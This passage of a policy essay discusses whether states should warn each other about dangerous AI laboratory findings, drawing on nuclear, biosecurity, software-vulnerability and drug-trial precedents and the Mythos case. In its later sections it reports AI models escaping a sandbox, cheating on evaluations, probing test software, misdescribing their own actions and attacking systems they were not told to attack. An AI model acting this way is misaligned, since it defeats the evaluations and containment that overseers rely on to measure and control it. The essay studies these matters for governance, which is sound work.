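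Two scientific journals accepted the papers. The NIH had funded both projects, so an American advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the papers before publication, and in December it asked the researchers to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. WHO publicly expressed concern at the end of that month. In January 2012 the researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which eventually lasted a year. In its notice of a meeting that February, reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Preliminary Consultation on H5N1 Research Issues* (2012), WHO wrote that others had asked it to "facilitate a process". Newspapers were already covering the dispute when WHO came in as a mediator.

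A country that finds a new flu virus of this kind in nature has to notify WHO. In *Laboratory created A H5N1 viruses transmissible between ferrets* (2012), the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) considered whether the same duty applied to a virus made in an experiment. It thought there was a case that it did, and also a case for a notice through the EU's own early warning system. Fidler pointed out that the Regulations do not regulate scientific research. The two positions are compatible, because a state can report the result of an experiment without anyone regulating the experiment. But officials who believe that research is outside the system are probably less likely to think of notifying WHO, and AI developers could make the same argument about unreleased models.

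The board reviewed the work when the researchers wanted to publish, which is roughly when the deployment decision comes for an AI model. By then the viruses had existed for months, and so had the danger that they might escape. But the early reports were unreliable. According to ECDC, Fouchier had said that the infections sometimes killed the ferrets, but the Dutch paper reported that none of the ferrets infected through the air had died. ECDC complained in February 2012 that nobody could do a proper risk assessment without seeing the data. The board reversed its decision on 30 March after learning more, and the full papers appeared in May and June, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*. A notice in September 2011 would have overstated the danger, and waiting for full publication would have delayed it by about nine months.

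Withholding the details was risky too. Under a WHO agreement from May 2011, countries where flu viruses circulate share samples and receive some of the benefits, such as vaccines. ECDC feared that the agreement would be in danger if the Dutch scientists could not give their results to the people who had supplied the original viruses. Country B might react similarly if it learned that country A had withheld a finding about country B's hospitals.

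The H5N1 case is closer to an AI laboratory finding than the smallpox case is. Well-meaning experts produced the danger on purpose, they measured it in a substitute for the real world, and the details could help an attacker. But health laboratories could watch birds for the virus's specific combination of mutations, each of which had already appeared in nature, though never all together. Country B has no comparable marker to look for after hearing that somebody's model can break into its hospitals. The smallpox case is more like finding a copy of a model's weights on a server where it should not be. A simple rule would suit that case well, provided that governments first agreed which models' weights should be kept where.

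### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention on warning each other of nuclear accidents. It now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

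In the text, the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the duty to notify depends on three conditions:

- there has been an accident involving one of the listed facilities or activities, such as a reactor or the transport of nuclear fuel;
- a release of radioactive material "occurs or is likely to occur";
- the release has crossed a border or may cross one, and could matter for another state's radiological safety.

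The state must then notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, either directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. It must do this "forthwith", but the rule sets no deadline in hours.

If a reactor's cooling system fails but the building around it holds, the convention probably applies, although no radiation has escaped and none may. This is a clear example of a binding duty on states to warn each other before harm occurs. But the duty begins only once there has been an accident. The convention does not require a state to tell its neighbours about a hazard such as a crack that an inspector finds in a reactor during a routine shutdown. Information about such faults can travel through slower technical channels. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that the IAEA runs three separate reporting systems, for power plants,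 fuel facilities and research reactors. In terms of the sorting rule above, the convention covers real-world events and the more serious near misses, but not laboratory findings.

Under the convention, the state sends the data it has at the time, including the "assumed or established cause", and adds to it as the emergency develops. It may give information in confidence, and each party must have a contact point that is available at all times. But the convention sets no numerical threshold for "likely" or "radiological safety significance", and the state where the accident happened judges both. States may also report other nuclear accidents voluntarily. Nuclear weapons are not on the convention's list of covered facilities and activities, but the five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would voluntarily report accidents with them. Governments that want to keep military AI out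 of a warning treaty might accept a similar voluntary arrangement.

Notification rules are easier to write for reactors than for AI models, because engineers can estimate the chance of a release from temperatures and pressures, and monitors measure what escapes in becquerels, a unit that every country uses. More importantly, neighbouring countries can measure a release themselves, so a government that hides a large one has to expect that somebody downwind will detect it, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. No instrument lets one country detect a dangerous model in another's data centre, so it depends on being told. "Likely to occur" is also harder to apply to AI, because the chance that somebody will steal or misuse a model depends on what people choose to do.

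Another problem is that the convention directs the first warning to the states that the release may physically reach, which depends on wind and distance, whereas the hospital model could affect any country that uses the software. A model's ability also remains, unlike a nuclear emergency, which eventually ends.

### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to break in. The European Union and China both require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, but at different points.

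The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are already exploiting. A vulnerability qualifies if there is reliable evidence that somebody malicious has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning this, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties apply from 11 September 2026. The reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally forwards them to its counterparts in other member states where the product is on sale.

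Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that researchers find in good-faith testing, though they may voluntarily report such flaws and near misses. In the hospital case, the maker of the patient-records program would have to report the flaw only after an attacker had used it. An AI model's use of the flaw on an isolated copy would not be enough.

Under a rule that three Chinese government agencies issued in July 2021, a company that learns of a security vulnerability in its product must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The rule also forbids sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. The Chinese government therefore hears about laboratory findings very early, while foreign governments may not hear at all. A treaty on AI warnings could conflict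 with national laws of this kind.

In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of a huge number of programs, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

Security experts have objected even to the EU's limited version of early reporting. In October 2023 more than 50 of them wrote to European officials and lawmakers about the draft Cyber Resilience Act. They argued that many flaws would still have no fix at the 24-hour reporting deadline, so dozens of government agencies would have access to a running list of unfixed flaws, which hackers would try to steal. They also warned that governments might use the list for spying, and that researchers might stop reporting flaws to companies, or companies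 might stop welcoming the reports, if each one set off a legal process. They wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attack, and a deadline that began only when a fix was available. The final act kept the 24-hour deadline but lets a national team delay forwarding a report, in exceptional cases, on security grounds.

There is some circumstantial evidence for the worry about spying. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that China's national vulnerability database usually published flaws faster than its American equivalent, but was slower to publish those most useful to hackers. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, runs the database, and the company concluded that the ministry was probably checking whether it could use those flaws before publishing them. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese hackers' growing use of previously unknown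 flaws probably reflected the first full year of the 2021 rule, though better tools could also explain the increase. In 2023 researchers writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced a route by which reports to the industry ministry could reach a bureau of the Ministry of State Security.

Western governments have kept flaws for their own use as well. America's National Security Agency reportedly exploited a hole in Windows for more than five years before it warned Microsoft in early 2017. Someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting the hole, and in May 2017 criminals or spies used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. Nobody had reported the hole to the agency, so the case is weak evidence about reporting laws, but it illustrates the risk of a government keeping a flaw secret.

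The objection that a warning can help attackers is weaker for AI findings, as long as the notice is short. A good description of an unpatched software flaw gives an attacker most of what an attack requires, whereas a notice that a certain model can break into patient-records programs does not give the reader the model. The notice would still tell foreign spies which company to steal the model from, and if the sender attached the full test record, the recipient would also learn the flaw that the model exploited.

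A vulnerability is in a particular program, and anyone with a copy of that program can check that it is real. Once users have installed the patch, the secret is of little use. A model's ability has no such fix, so country B could only prepare, for example by updating its hospital systems faster or disconnecting them from the internet.

### Drug trials

American rules on drug trials come closest to treating a laboratory finding and an injury alike. A company testing a new drug on people must tell the FDA and the doctors running the trials about any serious and unexpected reaction that there is reason to think the drug caused. It has 15 days, or seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. The 15-day limit also applies to results from tests on animals or in laboratory dishes that suggest a significant risk to people exposed to the drug. Examples are signs that it causes cancer or birth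 defects, or serious organ damage at doses close to those that people receive.

A drug company's time limit for reporting starts when it determines that the information qualifies for a report, a step that resembles internal confirmation in an AI company. The drug company must review new safety information promptly, but it does not have to report every unusual result in rats. Under the rules, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the problem. A similar clause might make an AI developer or a government less reluctant to send a notice that could turn out to be wrong.

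Companies have responded by reporting too much. FDA staff audited 160 urgent safety reports on cancer drugs and judged only 22 to be informative. Companies risk little by sending a useless report but may get into serious trouble for omitting an important one. Governments in an AI warning system would probably have the opposite incentive, since each notice would reveal something about their own industry, but developers reporting to their governments might well over-report as drug companies do.

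Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed in 1994 on a common standard for safety reports from drug trials, which also covers major findings from animal studies. A company running trials in several countries reports directly to each country's regulator, so no state has to decide whether to warn another. AI developers could in principle report to regulators in every country where they offer a model. This would leave out unreleased models and countries without a capable regulator.

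The comparison with drugs is also weakest for unreleased models. The duty to report animal results applies only once people are taking the drug. Before that, a company submits its laboratory results when it applies to begin the first trial, and the regulator can refuse. A drug that is still in the laboratory rarely harms anyone outside it, but in the breaches of 2026, AI models acted on outside systems while companies were still testing them. Most governments also have no power to refuse permission for the next stage.

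Drug companies can also measure danger by dose. A toxicologist can say that damage appeared in rats at twice the amount a patient would receive, and regulators have decades of experience, some of it disappointing, in judging what a result in rats means for people. The closest equivalent in a hacking test would be to compare the attempts, time and money the testers used with what a real attacker could manage. Developers sometimes publish such figures, but there is no standard measure equivalent to a dose. If one developer's model broke into the hospital software in 14 of 20 attempts and another's did so once in 200, a rule based on "significant risk" would leave each company to decide whether it had to report its own result.

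## Deciding whether a laboratory finding should count

The hospital case is invented, but something close to it happened in early 2026. Anthropic found in its own testing that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could break into much of the software the world's computers run on. Nobody had yet used it to hurt anyone. No rule appears to have required Anthropic or the American government to tell other states, so the company and a few officials decided whom to tell.

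### The Mythos case

The model showed signs of unusually strong general abilities while it was still in training. Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems, and for the first time held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. Staff began using it on 24 February. Anthropic describes this in the model's system card, its published report on the model's abilities and risks. Tests showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

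On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it would not release it to the public. Instead, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 named partners, all American, and about 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic said it had briefed senior American officials before the launch. A company official told Defense One that they included people at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American infrastructure from hackers, and at the Commerce Department's AI centre (*Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*, 2026).

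Britain was the only other country to get Mythos in the first weeks. Its AI Security Institute published an evaluation within two weeks of the announcement, so it must have had the model by shortly after 7 April and may have had it earlier. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to the law firm CMS in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

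Other governments seem to have learned of the model from the announcement. A New York Times article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, describes their reactions. The European Central Bank began asking banks about their defences. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency met Anthropic staff in San Francisco to find out how the model worked. China's embassy in Washington said China was not familiar with the specifics, although many Chinese banks and government agencies run software in which the model had found flaws.

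The information spread slowly even inside the American government. On 21 April, CISA still had no access to the model, while the National Security Agency was using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic briefed the technology chiefs of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, a month after the launch, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

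The European Union waited longest for access. The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times in the first two weeks, but they could not agree on how to share the model. European law gave the Commission little leverage. CMS doubted that the AI Act covered a model not on the EU market. At the end of May Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But an ENISA spokesperson said that the two sides were still agreeing on conditions (quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*).

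On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was a model with stronger safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

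The order seems to have been a response to a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details, and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. More than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with extra safeguards.

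ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing the model but did not have the newest version, 5.1 (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). The confirmation came 156 days after the April announcement. By then ENISA also had access to two OpenAI models (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

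### What a duty to notify would have changed

If a treaty had required the United States to tell other governments about the hacking ability once Anthropic had accepted the result, the notice could hardly have gone out before staff began using the model on 24 February. Other governments would therefore have learned of the ability at most six weeks earlier than they did.

Six weeks could still have been useful. By early June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, disclosing and patching them had become the slow part of the work, as Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Even before a flaw is found, a health ministry can list the systems its hospitals run, hire people and cut the time it takes to install updates, and starting earlier helps with all of these.

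A notice would not have shortened the much longer wait for access, because a duty to warn does not require sharing the model. The Commission knew from 7 April that the model existed, and it spent the next five months trying to get access to it.

The American government might also have complied grudgingly. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 organisations to 120, partly because it feared misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Officials who opposed wider access would probably have sent as little as a treaty allowed.

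A duty to notify might have made more difference in June. The government acted on a test result, did not publish its order, and left allies to find out when the models stopped working. If it had been required to send them its reasons, Britain's institute could have checked the jailbreak quickly, since it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

Anthropic was also unusually willing to publicise its finding. If a developer kept a similar result secret, foreign governments could not learn of it from an announcement, so a duty to notify would matter far more.

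### Why a test result might be enough

One reason to count a laboratory finding is that the time to prepare is short, and a state that waits for the first attack loses it. In April, Anthropic expected others to widely release models with similar hacking skills in around 18 months. By June, it expected many companies to have them within six to 12 months.

The harm may also be irreversible. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are on the internet, or make a hospital's leaked records private again. In 1974 Arrow and Fisher showed that when an action could do permanent damage and its effects are uncertain, keeping the choice open until more is known has value, which they called quasi-option value. By the same reasoning, a government has grounds to act early on a warning, because it can scale back its defences if the finding turns out to be wrong but cannot undo the harm.

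The people who can see the danger are not the people who would suffer from it. A developer in country A knows what its model can do, and country B's health ministry knows which hospitals are behind on their software updates, but neither has the other's information. Developers also have the least incentive to report what they see, and *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this to argue for making reports compulsory.

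The last reason is that one laboratory's result is some evidence of what other developers' next models will be able to do. OpenAI released its own security model, less capable than Mythos at finding flaws, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. The founder of the security company AISLE showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as a breakthrough. If small models can do part of the work, more people can already do it, and other governments have more reason to prepare, even if Anthropic oversold its model, as sceptics concluded from the AISLE result. I think this is the strongest of the four reasons, because it holds even if the developer guards its own model perfectly.

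### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez and colleagues worked at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, with the think tank The Future Society. They wanted a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and older warning systems, and kept eight. Officials apply them in order:

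1. **Cause.** Did an AI system help to cause the incident? If it is unclear, the incident stays in while officials look for more evidence.
2. **Scope.** Does the incident fall in an excluded field, such as military use? The framework itself excludes none.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has somebody taken the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that anyone has contained the theft? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or shut down a system? One yes is enough to escalate.
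4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? If so, officials assess the combined harm. They look back about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar kind of deployment and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. **Severity.** Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, they escalate.
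6. **Spread.** Has the incident harmed people in two or more countries, or is harm spreading across a border in a way that needs foreign help to contain or cannot be reversed? If so, they escalate. If harm is spreading across a border but neither of those applies, they send an alert.
7. **Irreversibility.** Has permanent harm in one country had consequences in others? If so, they escalate.
8. **Near misses.** Did somebody narrowly avert severe harm, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? If so, they send an alert.

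The framework has three possible outcomes. Escalation mobilises an international response, an alert gives other countries information or support, and "discard" means no international action is needed.

The seventh criterion is whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the damage to society. For each of these four, officials estimate the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. They start with the worst figure consistent with the first reports and revise it later, which applies the quasi-option idea.

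The third criterion is the only one that does not depend on harm. Gomez and colleagues justify it with three conditions, all of which must hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single actor can see both how the risk develops and the harm that results.

They tried the framework on ten real incidents:

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
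| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, some of them children | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
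| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

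The framework worked best on single, severe events with a clear AI role and worked poorly on harm that builds up slowly. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any one category, and the paper gives two different explanations for why the Grok case escalated: the combined severity of the images and their spread across borders. The paper also excluded the targeting case on military grounds, although the second criterion contains no military exclusion. The sample was only ten incidents, the researchers evaluated their own framework, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The results are therefore better evidence of where such a procedure runs into problems than of how often it is right.

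### Does the question start only at production use?

Gomez and colleagues consider escalation only for systems in production use, not for those a developer is still testing internally. None of their ten incidents was a laboratory finding. The closest was the Moltbook database, where researchers found a dangerous security hole before criminals were known to have used it, but the platform was already live.

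The limit keeps the number of cases down and spares officials from judging unfinished models. Their three conditions support it only in part.

Having little time to intervene is no reason to wait until a model is in production use before warning other states, because governments can still prepare before release and have much less time to do so afterwards. A well-guarded model in a laboratory is less urgent than one in criminals' hands, which is a reason to send the warning more slowly but not to withhold it.

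The second condition is the hardest for a laboratory finding to meet. Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low. Even for hacking, the ability that led the company to withhold the model, severe harm was less likely while it controlled the weights than if they had been published. But the likelihood of harm also depends on theft and on how fast others catch up, and both can happen without a release. The Next Web reported that a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced.

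A laboratory finding fits the spirit of the visibility condition well. No harm has occurred, but the developer can see the AI's ability, and only other countries can see how exposed they are to it.

The conditions are a good reason not to treat most laboratory findings as emergencies, but they don't justify leaving such findings out of the framework, because an alert would suit many of them. At present the hospital finding would probably end in "discard", because the eighth criterion covers narrowly averted harm and nothing went wrong in the hospital case.

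Two of the immediate triggers can also occur before any production use. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a developer can lose control of one during a test. In one demonstration, Mythos escaped its sandbox (the closed test environment), got broad internet access and emailed the researcher running the evaluation. By the sorting rule described earlier, this was at least a near miss. "Production use" is also hard to define. Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos for six weeks before the announcement, and about 50 organisations used it afterwards without a general release.

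### Objections

The number of notices need not be large, although most new frontier models may soon cross some threshold. Nine companies had published thresholds at the end of 2025. If each released four major models a year and every model led to a notice, governments would receive 36 notices a year, which a small team could read. The bigger problem is that the notices might all contain much the same information. Drug companies already send regulators many safety reports of little use. A rule could reduce the repetition by requiring a full notice only when a model goes clearly beyond what earlier notices have described, and a one-line entry when another developer catches up.

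Some notices will be false alarms, and the June order shows the risk. The government acted on a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, revealed nothing special about the model, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks. It may not have been a pure false alarm, since Anthropic strengthened the safeguards before the model came back. But most of the damage came from cutting off access. A confidential notice that other states could check and the sender could withdraw would have done much less damage, though a worried recipient might still overreact.

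Companies could also use notices to advertise. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the Mythos launch "very much a PR play", though he also thought the people panicking about its implications were right. Keeping notices confidential would remove most of their publicity value.

Governments will object that notices expose secrets and that rivals might read them as a threat or a boast. A notice gives away little when the developer intends to announce the finding anyway. Anthropic, for example, publicly disclosed far more about Mythos than a notice would need to contain. The objection is stronger when a government wants to use the ability itself. Defense One noted that American agencies already stockpile hacking tools, and the National Security Agency was among the first users of Mythos. Such a government will not be eager to notify, however the rule is worded. A rule can still limit what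 notices expose by asking for the kind of ability and its likely consequences, but not for methods or unpatched flaws.

A duty to report may also discourage developers from testing thoroughly, or at all, if a bad result would bring in foreign governments. This is less of a concern for hacking, because the skill that makes a model dangerous also makes it valuable. Anthropic charged Glasswing partners for using Mythos, and staff would have noticed its coding ability in ordinary work. Developers don't sell models for their ability to help with biological weapons, so they could more easily avoid discovering that ability. For abilities of that kind, a duty to report needs to come with a duty to test, and perhaps a rule that bars regulators from punishing a company for the finding itself.

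The most serious of these problems is that other states cannot check the trigger. No foreign government could have known in March that Anthropic had a finding to report. An independent institute can reduce the problem by repeating the test, as Britain's did with Mythos. Releasing the model also helps, because other governments can then test it themselves and ask why they heard nothing earlier. A state that hid a finding about a model it later allowed onto the market would therefore risk embarrassment. If the developer never released the model, the finding could stay secret much longer.

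### Four possible rules

States could choose among at least four rules. They could report only real-world events, always report laboratory findings on a short list, report whenever a model crosses any capability threshold, or report laboratory findings separately from incidents.

| Rule | Mythos before 7 April | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world events only | Not covered, unless the sandbox escape counted | Other states hear only after something has gone wrong |
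| Short list of findings | Covered, if the list included autonomous hacking | The list goes out of date |
| Any threshold crossing | Probably not covered under Anthropic's own policy | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| Separate track | Depends on what lets a finding onto the track | States may neglect it or use it to play down incidents |

A rule that counts only real-world events is the easiest to apply and check. It would have covered the breaches during testing in summer 2026, which affected outsiders. But it would not have required warning other governments about Mythos before the announcement, and it works only if countries can recover from the first serious incident.

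A treaty that relied on company thresholds to trigger warnings would probably have missed the year's best-known laboratory finding, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic assessed Mythos under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the system card, the assessment covered four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developer's wishes, and automated AI research. It did not cover hacking, and the company wrote that the policy had not required it to withhold the model.

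Companies can also change their thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of the policy that puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk. That may be a sensible way to run a company, since Mythos scored so high on many of the older tests that the results were no longer very informative, but it gives states very little on which to base a treaty.

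A short list, written by the states themselves, would work more like the list of four diseases that states must always report to the World Health Organization. It might include a model's ability to give a non-expert expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, and its ability to evade its developer's attempts to shut it down. Mythos would have met the second criterion. The list would need frequent revision. Gomez and colleagues expect their own triggers to need review and cite the EU's annual review of prohibited AI practices as a precedent. But if Anthropic was right that rivals would match Mythos within six to 12 months, a list revised once a year could be out of date before the next revision.

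Unlike the other three, the separate track specifies how a notice is sent but not what triggers it, so it can be combined with a short list. Governments would report incidents urgently, as real-world events. They would report listed findings confidentially and more slowly, without implying that anyone had done something wrong. Gomez and colleagues' distinction between escalation and alert also supports treating the two differently. The main risk is that a government embarrassed by an incident would relabel it a finding, so governments would first have to establish whether anything outside the test was affected.

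Combining a short list with a separate track looks like the best of these options. It would have covered Mythos, it does not depend on thresholds that companies set for themselves, and it keeps laboratory findings from competing with emergencies for officials' attention. The theft of a listed model's weights and a developer's loss of control over such a model both belong on the urgent track, even if nobody has yet suffered harm. Dozens of near-identical notices in the first few years, or none from countries known to have leading developers, would be a reason to narrow the list or drop the duty.

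The hospital finding would not automatically qualify. The model broke into one program on an isolated machine, and the testers had told it to. Its place on the list depends on whether the flaw was new, how much help the model had, and whether the model could break into other software the same way.

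## Judging how strong a finding is

Suppose country B's health ministry hears about the hospital finding and wants to know how worried to be. Real hospitals are in danger only if the model got in by a route that exists outside the test, if it could use that route on a network with alarms and staff, and if somebody who wants to attack a hospital can run it. Testers can check the route by reading the log of what the model did, and with more work they can imitate a defended network. They can learn almost nothing from their tests about who will end up with the model.

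### What the tests of Mythos Preview left out

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview two kinds of hacking test, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The first was a set of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of characters. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was the simulated company network mentioned earlier, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts.

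AISI tested Mythos Preview on a network with no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also told the model to attack and gave it the network access that a criminal would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

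Because of these omissions, the result overstates the danger to a bank with a security team on duty all night, but they make little difference for a rural hospital where nobody watches the network after six o'clock. The same finding should therefore worry some countries more than others, and the country receiving the warning can judge better than the sender how closely the test resembles its own hospitals.

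The evaluation also understated the model's abilities in some ways. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still getting further as it approached the cap. It failed on Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that imitates industrial control systems. But it got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the failure does not show how skilled it is with industrial controls.

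A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The April result may have been right for the April version, but a ministry relying on it would have been out of date by mid-May. AISI also shortened its estimate of how long models' hacking abilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The newest models then exceeded that pace too, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports.

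### When a benchmark stands in for a real task

Hacking tests, like real hacking, take place on computers. Biology tests are further from the real danger, because most consist of questions to a model about laboratory work, while the danger comes from people doing that work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, recruited 10 people with no science background and 47 with some, and gave them written, multiple-choice and programming tasks. A novice could do well in such a study without doing any laboratory work.

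Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Nobody taught them the methods. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

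Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a model fitted after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

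So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit in the main outcome. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests some benefit. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it increasingly thought it would have helped.

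The trial is good evidence that, in mid-2025, high scores on biology benchmarks overstated what a beginner could do with a model. It is much weaker evidence about today's models, which are more than a year newer, and about trained biologists or people who have more than eight weeks to work. A state that receives a notice based on a biology benchmark should still ask whether anyone has tested people on the task, and with which model.

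### Errors that cause false alarms

A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Testers call it cheating when a model reaches its goal by a shortcut the task should not allow, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. In the hospital case, the testers might have left a file containing the administrator's password on the machine. A model that found the file could log in and take full control, and the result would look alarming even if real hospitals have no such file.

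AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it has examined for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target and probed the software that ran the test. Asking the models about it afterwards did not help much, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses another AI model to flag suspicious runs, and its staff read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. It believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published figures, though it cannot be certain.

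Cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

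Counting cheating as failure can hide an ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have managed without it. In a hacking test, the shortcut itself is sometimes evidence. AISI once set up a puzzle wrongly, so that nobody could solve it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but it is good evidence that the model will attack systems nobody told it to attack, though not that it could have solved a working version of the puzzle.

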